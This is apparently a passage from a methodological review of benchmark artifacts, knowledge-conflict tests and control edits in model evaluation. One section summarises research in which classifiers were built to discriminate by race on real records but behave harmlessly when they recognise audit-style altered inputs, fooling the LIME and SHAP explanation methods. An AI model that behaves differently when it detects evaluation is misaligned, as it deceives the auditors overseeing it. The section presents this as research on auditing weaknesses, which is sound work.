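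Several benchmarks from 2022 and 2023, including CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList, used programs to write their incorrect captions. The programs replaced a word, swapped two words, shuffled the whole sentence or inserted a "not". The results included "The grass is eating the horse" and captions that were not sentences.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested whether models needed the pictures to choose the correct caption. They used two text-only models: Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and another that rates its grammar. Each chose the caption it rated higher. They compared these with 17 versions of CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model beat every version of CLIP. The table shows five of the ten tasks.

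| Task | Better text-only model (%) | Best CLIP model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8 (plausibility) | 32.7 |
| ARO, swapped attributes | 82.6 (plausibility) | 63.4 |
| ARO, shuffled COCO captions | 74.3 (grammar) | 44.9 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7 (plausibility) | 77.0 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5 (plausibility) | 87.9 |

The researchers then built a replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, from COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. They instructed ChatGPT to write incorrect captions that were grammatical and sensible. To replace an object, for example, ChatGPT listed the nouns in the caption, chose one, proposed a substitute and wrote the new sentence. In a caption about two bears play-fighting in the water, the older method had changed the water to soda, while ChatGPT changed the bears to a flock of ducks. The researchers left out shuffled captions, which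 are rarely fluent, and negated ones, which can be identified by the word "no" or "not".

People then compared the new captions with the pictures and removed any captions that happened to be true. For instance, changing "child" to "girl" in a caption about a child on a sofa may leave the caption correct.

The last step, adversarial refinement, removed items until neither text-only model could do better than guessing. For each pair of captions, the researchers subtracted the wrong caption's rating from the right caption's, once for plausibility and once for grammar. They plotted the two differences on a square centred on zero, divided it into 100 × 100 cells, and matched each cell with the one directly opposite through the centre, where the differences are the same size but have opposite signs. They then discarded items at random from the fuller of the two cells until both held the same number.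 For example, if 50 pairs favoured the right caption by a certain margin and 20 favoured the wrong one by that margin, they would discard 30 of the 50.

SugarCrepe's final set has 7,512 items covering seven types of change. On each type, Vera scores just over 49% and the grammar model exactly 50%, while people score at least 97%. The wrong captions were also better than those from older methods before any filtering. To compare them fairly, the researchers ran the older methods on the same photographs. People judged 100 pairs of swapped captions and found SugarCrepe's more sensible in 68 cases and the older method's in 4.

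SugarCrepe also made a popular training method, which teaches CLIP to reject wrong captions, look less effective. On old-style swaps, a model given ordinary further training scored 68.8%, while one trained on swapped captions scored 94.5%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the scores were 70.8% and 76.2%. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the model trained on swapped captions had mostly learned to recognise badly made captions. This may not explain the whole difference, because SugarCrepe's captions also differ from the training examples in other ways. But a lack of room for improvement cannot explain the small gain on SugarCrepe's swaps, since humans scored 99.5% on them.

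### The cues that remained

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, surveyed 17 caption benchmarks, including SugarCrepe, and found that most still had exploitable biases. They trained a captioning model on pictures and text, trained it further on COCO captions, and then tested it on SugarCrepe's captions without the pictures. The model chose whichever caption had the higher likelihood per token. The table compares this "blind" model with a standard CLIP model that saw the pictures.

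| Change in the wrong caption | Blind captioner (%) | CLIP with pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 99.3 | 68.2 |
| Added object | 97.8 | 77.2 |
| Replaced attribute | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Replaced relation | 81.6 | 69.2 |
| Replaced object | 71.6 | 90.9 |
| Swapped attributes | 78.4 | 64.0 |
| Swapped objects | 74.4 | 61.4 |
| Average | 82.4 | 72.9 |

This is one of the smaller CLIP models, but the best of the 17 that Hsieh and colleagues tested on SugarCrepe averaged only 81.9%.

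Length is one of the remaining cues. A caption with an added object is longer than the original, so its total likelihood tends to be lower. Likelihoods were computed with LLaMA-13B, a language model that never saw the pictures and wasn't specially trained on COCO. Picking the caption with the higher total likelihood was right for 92.0% of added objects. Picking the one with the higher likelihood per token was right for 16.3%, so likelihood per token is also a strong cue, since picking the caption with the lower value would score 83.7%.

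The refinement step balanced the ratings of two models, but other models could still tell the right captions from the wrong ones. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used for filtering averages 52.7% in the 2025 tests. Two closely related models, trained for other language tasks, average 67.8% and 68.5%, and the unrelated Flan-T5 reaches 79.5%. Udandarao and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that people wrote the right captions and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. A filter based on a single model cannot guarantee that it removes every trace of this difference.

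They recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source and offering several of each. They also favour scoring items in groups, as the earlier benchmark Winoground does by having the model match two pictures with two captions. A model that ignores the pictures will choose the same caption for both, so it cannot get the whole group right by recognising an odd sentence.

### What detection does to a score

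A constructed example shows how much a cue can matter. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's altered items give themselves away, and a model gets all of those right by detection. If it solves 55% of the rest, its score is

$$0.40 \times 1 + 0.60 \times 0.55 = 0.73.$$

The published score would be 73%, although the model's accuracy without the cue is 55%. If the model scores 75% on the original items, its robustness gap would appear to be 2 points instead of 20. On items with two options, 55% is barely better than guessing.

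A more general version treats the cue's existence, its link to the answer and the model's use of it as separate quantities. Let $g$ be the share of items with a cue, $q$ the share of those items where following the cue gives the marked answer, and $u$ the share where the model follows it. If the model's accuracy without the cue is $a$ on every kind of item, its expected score is

$$S = (1 - gu)\,a + guq.$$

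The example has $g = 0.4$, $a = 0.55$ and $u = q = 1$. If the model follows the cue only half the time, its score falls to 64%. If it never follows the cue, its score is 55%. If it always follows the cue but the cue always points to a wrong answer ($q = 0$), its score is 33%, which understates the model's ability.

SugarCrepe's figures show why correcting every model's score with the $g$ from a partial-input baseline can fail. If the blind captioner recognises some items and guesses the rest, its 82.4% implies that it recognises about 65% of them. If CLIP got all of those items right by using the same cue, its 72.9% would mean that it solved only 23% of the others, far below the 50% it would get by guessing. CLIP must therefore leave much of the cue unused. The scores for added attributes suggest the same, since the blind captioner gets nearly all of them right and CLIP about two thirds.

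### Whether a model uses the cue

To find out whether a model uses a cue, a tester has to change the cue and keep the rest of the item the same, which is difficult when the cue is a word. *Competency Problems* examined whether models relied on the words that failed its test. Swapping those words for others would have turned most sentences into nonsense, so the paper tested the models on single words instead. A model trained on SNLI rated "contradiction" 12.5 percentage points more likely, on average, when given words that had appeared unusually often with that answer than when given words that had not. For the other two answers, the differences were 14.7 and 7.9 points. The paper acknowledges that a model may treat a word differently when it appears in a sentence.

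Layout is easier to change without affecting meaning. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, studied benchmarks for programs that distinguish human writing from a language model's. They trained a simple classifier on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the frequency of line breaks, without access to the words. On one set of scientific abstracts, it scored 0.997 out of 1. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks and double spaces of their source files, while most of the machine-written ones were a single clean block. Every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine-written ones.

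To see which detectors relied on this layout cue, the researchers gave machine-written abstracts the layout of human ones without changing a word. As a control, they also reformatted the abstracts in the usual machine layout. On three collections with the cue, the human layout lowered one popular detector's "machine" score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.20 to 0.27 more than the control did. On the same abstracts, the difference was 0.12 to 0.14 for an OpenAI detector and close to zero for a third detector, RADAR, so only the first two relied on the cue.

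Another collection had the opposite pattern, with line breaks only in the machine-written texts. Applying the human layout, which had no line breaks, raised the most sensitive detector's "machine" score relative to the control. This is expected if the detector associated line breaks with human authors, and it shows that reformatting does not always lower the score.

### Internal signals and stated judgements

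Asking a model whether an item makes sense seems a simpler way to find out what it has noticed. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) compared such answers with signals inside the model. They used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from a study of human readers. In both stories of one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. One story first describes her as someone who never worries about her diet, and the other as someone who has been a strict vegetarian for ten years.

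The researchers tested six open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. They used perplexity, which rises as likelihood per token falls, to measure how unlikely the cheeseburger sentence was under each model. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the incoherent version from the numbers a model computes while processing the text. They then asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. The table shows how accurately each method separated coherent from incoherent stories for three of the models.

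| Model | Perplexity | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Stated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated coherent stories 6.63 on average and incoherent ones 6.61, although a probe could separate them with 80% accuracy. The two models that reasoned before answering did not do reliably better, and one of them sometimes flagged harmless details. A tester relying on the models' ratings would have underestimated how much information about the incoherence was available. But a probe doesn't show whether the model uses that information, and both the probe and perplexity require the tester to know which sentence to examine.

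The internal signal may also reflect surprise more than contradiction. A third version of each story explains the clash away. In Mary's case, a friend had wrongly assumed that she was the vegetarian, so the cheeseburger is unexpected but consistent with the story. Probes distinguished this version from the incoherent one with only 41% to 64% accuracy, compared with 80% to 92% when distinguishing the ordinary coherent version from the incoherent one. This is a problem for using such signals to check counterfactual items, which often contain surprising facts by design. The study is small and did not include any leading commercial models.

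Whether a model mentions a problem also depends on whether it can produce an answer anyway. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) added invented statements to the questions in school mathematics problems. Some supplied a number the model could use, such as the price at which Jones sells each item. Others, such as Jones's birthplace, were equally unsupported by the problem but gave the model nothing to calculate with. A model given the birthplace replied that the total could not be determined because the problem contained no financial information, but when given an invented price of $3, it multiplied by 14 and answered $42.

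Across four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters, the share of responses calling the question unanswerable was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the invented statement was usable. Madiraju also compared questions that asked about a missing fact with questions that asserted an invented value for it. The smallest model pointed out the problem in 86.7% of cases when the fact was missing, but in 48.7% when the question asserted a value. On questions about encyclopaedia passages, its rate fell from 94.7% to 52.7%, while two other models pointed out nearly every problem in both conditions.

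Nobody had told the models to reject information that appeared only in the question, and Madiraju acknowledges that it is reasonable to accept the price and calculate from it. The results therefore show that a model's failure to mention a problem is weak evidence that it noticed nothing, not that the models failed a check. This matters for counterfactual items, which nearly always supply a usable value. A benchmark that only deletes facts would also be misleading about how models respond to altered ones.

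### When behaviour depends on detection

A model that can recognise altered items could also behave differently on them in ways unrelated to marks. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with the two explanation methods in the case that Mase and colleagues cite. LIME and SHAP both estimate which features influence a classifier's prediction by altering a record many times and observing how the output changes, and auditors can use them to look for racial bias.

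The researchers built classifiers that predicted entirely from race or sex when a record looked real, and from a harmless feature when it looked altered. One test used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, and race alone decided the predictions on the real records. LIME still ranked the harmless feature as the most important for every defendant they checked, and SHAP did so for 84% of the defendants.

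The deception worked only because the altered records were easy to recognise. When the researchers made the classifier worse at telling them from real ones, both methods again identified race as the most important feature. *SHLIME* (2025), a later attempt to defend against the deception, starts from the same observation that altered records often look unlike real data, and illustrates it with the Florida records.

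If a model's behaviour depends only on the item it receives, the rate of any behaviour can differ between originals and altered items by at most the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$. With a distance of 0.05, a model that discriminates on 60% of real records must do so on at least 55% of altered ones. With a distance of 0.9, it could discriminate on 60% of real records and on none of the altered ones. Slack and colleagues built their classifiers to deceive, so their experiment shows that such a model is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

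## Contradictory passages and the choice between the text and remembered facts

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between a passage given to a model and the facts the model remembers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes such conflicts from contradictions among the given texts. A carelessly edited passage can create both, because the new fact contradicts the model's memory as well as the dependent facts left unchanged in the passage. If the model gives its remembered answer, the tester can't tell which contradiction was responsible.

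Between 2021 and 2024, researchers reached nearly opposite conclusions about how often models answer from memory in these tests. They made their passages in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement, but they also used different models, questions and instructions.

### Replacing the answer and nothing else

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used a method called entity substitution. Their program picked questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number. It then replaced that answer with another of the same type wherever it occurred in the supporting passage, and left the rest of the passage unchanged. In the main experiments, the replacement was chosen at random from the answers in the same dataset. One question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and in the original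 passage the country declares war on Germany on 6 April 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when the passage was altered so that the country declared war on Taiwan that day.

The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then counted how often it gave the original answer, the substitute or something else when it received the altered passage. Their memorization ratio is

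$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substitutes. All other answers drop out. A model that gives 50 original answers and 50 substitutes has a ratio of 50%, and so does a model that gives 10 of each and 80 other answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) adds that a low ratio is uninformative if the model may never have known the original answer. Longpre and colleagues' filter doesn't exclude this, since a model can answer the original item correctly just by reading the passage.

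T5, an older language model, was trained to answer questions from passages. After training on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, it gave the original answer to altered items up to 20% of the time, depending on the test set. After training on NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, it did so up to 75% of the time. Many answers matched neither the original nor the substitute. In a sample of 40 such answers, almost half appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, when a passage was altered to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated it as "the oiled bird".

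Some failures to follow the passage had little to do with contradictions. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter, the model still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Training also mattered, because a search program had supplied the training passages and some did not contain the answer, so the model could do well by memorising answers. In one comparison, the memorisation ratio was 27.1% for questions whose answers had appeared in the training data and 1.5% for the rest. Adding altered passages to the training data lowered the 27.1% to 1.9%.

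The researchers also had people check 80 to 100 examples of each kind of edit. The replacement fitted grammatically in 84% of the altered passages, compared with 98% for the original answers. This check would not catch a grammatical replacement that conflicts with the rest of the passage or with history, such as a declaration of war on Taiwan in 1917.

### Writing a new passage for the new answer

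In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that models were reacting to flaws in how passages had been edited. In their example, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produces the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." When asked for the capital of the USA, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The researchers pointed out that the country and the monument still fit the old answer, so they had a language model write a whole new passage for each new answer.

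They first asked each model a question without any passage and had it write an answer followed by a paragraph of reasons. They discarded the question if the model said it didn't know, but kept wrong answers, since these also came from memory. Asked for the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for example, a model might answer "Demis Hassabis" and describe how he founded and led the company. The researchers then replaced the answer with a different one, such as Jeff Dean, or with the correct answer from the dataset if the model's was wrong. They told ChatGPT to write a passage supporting the new answer, allowing it to invent evidence but asking it to be as realistic as possible.

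The researchers then checked entailment by having a separate language model judge whether each passage supported its answer. They kept a question only if both the remembered paragraph and the new passage passed. They reviewed 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 99%. Next, they checked answer consistency by giving each model its own remembered paragraph and repeating the question. If the answer changed, they discarded the question, because the model's remembered answer did not seem stable. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the answer changed in 2.3% of cases for Llama2-70B and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B. Of the 14,267 PopQA questions, 9,544 remained after every step for GPT-4 but only 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, so the models were scored on different sets of questions.

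In the main test, each model chose between the remembered answer, the new answer and "uncertain". With substituted passages on PopQA, the models often chose the remembered answer, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. The larger versions of Llama2 and Vicuna did so more often than the smaller ones. With newly written passages, the models mostly chose the new answer. The table gives memorization ratios (%) for newly written passages, with two passages in the prompt. StrategyQA consists of true-or-false questions that need multi-step reasoning. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier and newer ones have long replaced them, so the figures are now of historical interest.

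| Model | PopQA, both passages contradict memory | StrategyQA, both passages contradict memory | PopQA, one passage for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 2.6 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 13.0 | 65.4 |
| PaLM2 | 15.8 | 18.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3 | 9.5 | 52.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6 | 11.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0 | 11.6 | 58.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6 | 32.1 | 51.7 |

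Xie and colleagues concluded that models readily accept a contradictory text if it is coherent and convincing. They suggested that larger models kept the remembered answer more often when given substituted passages because these models are more sensitive to incoherence.

In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern on a larger scale. They took about 2.9 million claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts, replaced one entity in each, and had Llama-3-70B write supporting passages in the style of an encyclopaedia, a book or a news report. Some of the new claims were false, while others were set in the future or concerned a different person with the same name. One program checked that each passage supported its claim, and another checked that it contradicted the original evidence. They tested 12 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using questions that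 each model could answer both with and without a supporting passage. Every memorization ratio was below 50% when only the contradictory passage was available, and rose above 50% when a passage supporting the remembered answer was added.

Su and colleagues confirm that models often follow generated passages, but they did not test substituted passages for comparison, so their results don't show that coherence is the reason.

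### What else differed between the passages

Rewriting a passage removes traces of the old answer as well as contradictions. The sentence about London still contains "Washington", which is most of the old answer. A model could give that answer because it is in the text, without detecting that anything is wrong. In Xie and colleagues' PopQA results, the memorization ratio rose from at most 16% with two contradictory passages to between 43% and 65% with one passage on each side. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) likewise found that a model leaned towards the original answer when only some of its passages had been altered. Leftover facts in a single passage may similarly be weak evidence for the old answer.

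The new passages also contained stronger arguments for their answers. An encyclopaedia sentence usually mentions a capital in passing, while ChatGPT was told to write evidence for a claim. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that this affects which answer a model chooses. When they gave ChatGPT one passage for each answer, it chose the new answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the passage for the new answer down to the bare answer, the share fell to 18.8%. Cutting down the passage for the remembered answer hardly changed the result.

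The new passages were also not always believable. One that the paper presents as coherent makes Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France. It cites the French government's official website and mentions a royal palace in the town, but the kingdom ended in the 19th century, long before governments had websites. The passage is more coherent than the one about London because its sentences agree on the capital, but it is neither plausible nor realistic.

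Some of the new passages undermined their own claims. One claims that snow is black, then explains that its crystals reflect every colour, "resulting in a white appearance". Another argues that selfies are more dangerous than plague by comparing 259 deaths from selfies with 200 million from plague in the 14th century. Both were in the final dataset. The entailment check only tested whether a passage supported its answer, and a passage can support an answer in one sentence and contradict it in the next.

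The snow passage is one case where a model kept its remembered answer. Xie and colleagues reviewed 50 such cases and traced 34 to ambiguous passages, claims that contradict common sense, or questions that gave the answer away, such as one asking which sport "EuroBasket 1953" involved. The model may have rejected the claim about black snow because it is absurd or because the passage contradicts itself.

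Comparing substituted passages with generated ones therefore doesn't isolate the effect of coherence. A test that did would need two passages of about the same length and tone that both leave out the old answer, with a contradiction in only one of them.

### Real documents

Using real documents avoids the problem of editing. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) looked for questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, then gave it a real document with the right answer. When the question was which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, the remembered answer was malaria and the answer in the document was cholera. They used a language model to remove cases where the remembered answer did not contradict the document, for instance because it was just too broad.

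Across six sets of questions, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their remembered answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Llama2-7B and Mixtral gave the correct answer about 77% of the time on average, and switched to a different wrong answer about 21% of the time. Misreading the passage was therefore a much more common cause of failure than keeping the remembered answer.

These rates are far below the 20% and 75% that Longpre and colleagues reported. Realistic text may explain the gap, but so may other differences. The models were newer and had been trained to follow instructions. Their remembered answers were also wrong in every case, and a model may be more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Xie and colleagues found that models kept their remembered answers more often for well-known subjects. When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting its remembered answer and one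 contradicting it, its memorization ratio reached 80% on the most popular questions.

Kortukov and colleagues noticed that when a model kept a wrong answer from memory, that answer often appeared somewhere in the document, so they also tested whether its presence there affected the model's choice. For example, one model answered "Beyoncé" when asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show, although Coldplay was the headliner and Beyoncé a guest in the document. Depending on the dataset, Llama2-7B's remembered answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the documents where the model kept that answer, compared with 5% to 28% of all the documents.

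To see whether the model kept its remembered answer partly because that answer appeared in a document, the researchers replaced the answer's first token with a space wherever the answer appeared. On Natural Questions, the share of cases where Llama2-7B kept its answer fell from 1.4% to 0.7%. The share of correct answers did not rise, so the model had switched to other wrong answers.

They then did the reverse, adding the remembered answer after the document with the label "Unrelated text". The share of cases in which Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer rose from 0.4–3.4% to 6.6–12.5%, and Mixtral's rose from 0.1–6.2% to 2.8–16.1%. The added words contradicted nothing in the document, and the label marked them as irrelevant. Mentioning the old answer can therefore bring it back without any incoherence, so some of the effect that Xie and colleagues attributed to incoherence may come from such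 mentions.

### Plausible and implausible contradictions

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied how plausible the contradiction was and which source the model was supposed to use. They collected questions with at least two answers, each backed by an existing passage. For each model, they kept only the questions for which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the others across several wordings. The passage for a rejected answer served as the plausible contradiction. GPT-4o created the implausible one by rewriting the passage for the accepted answer. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, a plausible passage attributes them to the planet's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

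The researchers gave the models the same passages with different instructions. In one task, the model had to answer only from the passage, and the passage's answer counted as correct. In another, it had to ignore the passage, and the remembered answer counted as correct. Both tasks offered four options. The table shows accuracy (%), first with a plausible contradiction and then with an implausible one.

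| Model | Passage's answer counts as right | Remembered answer counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 → 38.2 | 18.4 → 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 → 55.1 | 11.9 → 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 → 4.8 | 31.6 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 → 42.6 | 48.5 → 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2 → 41.6 | 25.7 → 48.4 |

When the remembered answer was right, implausible passages raised every model's score, by 14 to 33 points. When the passage's answer was right, they lowered three models' scores and raised two. A gain on one task need not mean an equal loss on the other, because the instructions differed and a model could also choose one of the other options. The results for two models are weak evidence, because OLMo2-7B was tested on only 177 questions and OLMo2-13B scored 25.9%, about chance, on the passage task even when the passage agreed with its memory.

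The effect extends beyond small open models to GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model added in a revised version of the paper. When told to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted its memory, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. When it had to answer from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its memory.

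In a third task, the model only had to copy the sentence that answered the question. All five open models scored 2 to 9 points higher with implausible passages than with plausible ones. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because absurd claims are easier to tell apart from known facts. Implausibility that leads a model to reject a passage in one test may therefore help it find the answer in another.

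This experiment varies plausibility more directly than earlier ones but doesn't separate it from coherence. The instructions to GPT-4o allowed passages that broke the rules of logic as well as ones that contradicted common knowledge. The implausible passages were also machine-rewritten, while the plausible ones came from the source datasets.

Sun and colleagues also added explanations to the plausible passages. This raised scores on the passage task for four of the five open models and lowered scores on the memory task for all five. Because the explanations made the passages longer, the researchers also tested passages without explanations, repeated to about the same length. On the passage task, repetition helped at least as much as the explanations. Adding text can therefore change a model's answer without making the claim more plausible, which is another reason not to credit coherence alone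 for the success of Xie and colleagues' passages.

### The same answers under different scoring rules

Suppose a model reads 100 passages that contradict its memory and gives its remembered answer 70 times. It would score 70% on a test of resistance to misinformation but at most 30% on a test of faithfulness to the text. The second score would be lower if some of the other 30 answers matched neither the text nor its memory.

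Longpre and colleagues interpreted the same behaviour as both a fault and a possible strength in one paper. When a model gave the original answer after an ordinary substitution, they described this as over-reliance on memory. They also made deliberately nonsensical substitutions, after which the answer to whom you meet at the gates of heaven might be "the United Nations". When they replaced a number or date with a name, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. They took this as a sign that such models may be partly robust to misinformation.

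Incoherence can therefore raise a model's score in one test and lower it in the other. In the invented example below, a model reads 100 coherent passages and then incoherent versions of them, in which the facts that depend on the changed fact are left as they were. The table gives two possible outcomes for the incoherent versions.

| Passages | Remembered answer | Text's answer | Other answer | Memorization ratio |
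|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 40 | 50 | 10 | 44% |
| Incoherent, model returns to memory | 70 | 20 | 10 | 78% |
| Incoherent, model gives other answers | 40 | 30 | 30 | 57% |

If the model returns to memory, its resistance to misinformation appears to rise from 40% to 70%, while its faithfulness appears to fall from 50% to 20%. Neither change reflects how it treats coherent text. If it instead gives answers that are neither the false one nor the remembered one, its faithfulness falls to 30%. Resistance stays at 40% if it counts only remembered answers, but rises from 50% to 70% if it counts every answer except the false one. The memorization ratio also rises, from 44% to 57%, although the model gave no more remembered answers than before.

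More generally, let $r$, $s$ and $o$ be the shares of remembered answers, answers from the text and other answers. They add up to 1, so any changes caused by incoherence must satisfy

$$\Delta s = -(\Delta r + \Delta o).$$

A tester who reports all three shares lets readers see where the lost answers went. The memorization ratio alone does not.

Implausible contradictions can bias a score in either direction. In Sun and colleagues' passage task, Mistral-7B gave the text's answer more often when the contradiction was implausible, while Qwen2.5-14B gave it much less often. A tester therefore can't correct a published score by assuming that implausible contradictions always make models answer from memory more often.

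The appropriate score depends on what the tester told the model to do. When every passage contradicted the remembered answer, Xie and colleagues asked the model for an answer based on the given information "and your knowledge". A model that ignores a false passage about London and answers "Washington D.C." has arguably followed that instruction. In their experiment with added text, Kortukov and colleagues told the model to take its answer directly from the document, so a remembered answer was clearly a mistake.

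A vague question can also make a reasonable answer look like a failure to read. Some claims in Su and colleagues' benchmark are set in the future, such as Elon Musk running Google in 2035. If the question gives no year, the present-day answer is still defensible. The researchers added the year to such questions, and a description of the person to questions about people who share a name. When Llama-3-70B was given a passage supporting each answer, these additions cut its average memorization ratio from 67.5% to 8.3%. Much of its seeming preference for memory apparently came from not knowing which year or person the question was about.

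Even when the question and the instructions are clear, the program that marks the answers may rely on its own remembered facts. Sun and colleagues asked models for free-text answers and had GPT-4o compare them with an answer key. One passage claimed that people can treat a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the key said "yes" because the test was about the passage. The model repeated the passage's advice, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Such mistakes lower the faithfulness score of a model that followed the text. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The humans' agreement with each other was 0.90.

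## Control edits that separate the changed fact from general disturbance

A model that changes its answer after an edit may be responding to the new fact, but it might also have changed its answer after any rewording of that size, or when given the original text a second time. A tester can estimate how often answers change for these other reasons by applying a control edit, one that should not affect the answer, to the same items.

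Let $R_{\text{target}}$ be the share of items on which the model's answer changes after the edit of interest, and $R_{\text{control}}$ the share on which it changes after the control edit. The corrected effect is

$$E = R_{\text{target}} - R_{\text{control}}.$$

If 30% of answers change when the tester alters a fact and 12% change when the item is only reworded, the corrected effect is 18 points. This slightly understates the share of items the fact affects, because some answers would have changed for either reason. If the two causes are independent and never cancel each other out, that share is 18/88, or about 20%. On tests where the right answer should change, the tester can subtract accuracy losses instead of rates of changed answers.

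The subtraction is fair only if the control matches the target edit in everything except the changed fact. Both edits have to start from the same items, because a model's answers are less stable on harder items. The model also has to run with the same settings for both. The edits should change about the same amount of text, in similar places and in the same format.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to rate how urgently children in an emergency department needed care. They added a line of context to each case, such as the family's insurance status, and compared the rating with the one for the case alone. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed 16.02% of its ratings. Some of those changes may be a reaction to the extra line, whatever it contained. A closer control would compare two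 versions already in the study, one describing the patient as uninsured and the other as commercially insured, because both include the extra line and differ only in what it says.

### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang and colleagues built their study of medical questions around such a control. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical examination, excluding those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. In one version of each question, they swapped every gendered word. In the control version, GPT-5.2 paraphrased a randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of the question's tokens.

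The smaller of two DeepSeek models, with 8 billion parameters, changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. The corrected effect, which is the difference between these rates, is 0.8 points, or about seven questions, and is well within chance. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% and 6.0%, and its corrected effect of 1.4 points was barely statistically significant (p = 0.038). Gender did seem to affect the larger model's answers, but the uncorrected rate would have made the effect look five times as large.

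The researchers then repeated part of MedPerturb, a study that had found language models more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and style of writing. They used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant wording ("maybe", "I think") or added colourful wording ("really", exclamation marks). Using two Llama models and five measures of change, they made 120 comparisons between these edits and matched paraphrases. None of the gender comparisons were significant, and only five of the others were, all for colourful wording on the smaller model.

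The size of the control edit strongly affected how many answers changed. A paraphrase that changed 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the smaller Llama model's answers about managing at home, while one that changed 60% of the tokens changed 14%. Another, much smaller control added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Colourful wording changed 26 percentage points more answers than this sentence did, but only 17 points more than a matched paraphrase.

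Even the 17 points may be too high. Colourful wording often changed more than half of a description, and GPT-5.2 could not always write a paraphrase that changed as much. Among edits affecting over 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target amount of change, and the rest changed too little.

A method that subtracts so much might miss real effects, so the researchers tested it on a known one. They swapped the gendered words and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than it did with paraphrases. Making the patient a year older, which should not affect the answer, had little or no effect.

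They also tried a weaker control, giving the models the same description ten times with random variation in the output. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than this repetition did, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than the paraphrase control. The two tests used different statistics, which may account for part of the difference. Still, repeating a prompt measures only how much the output varies by chance, while a paraphrase also measures sensitivity to wording.

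### The repeated study of race and gender

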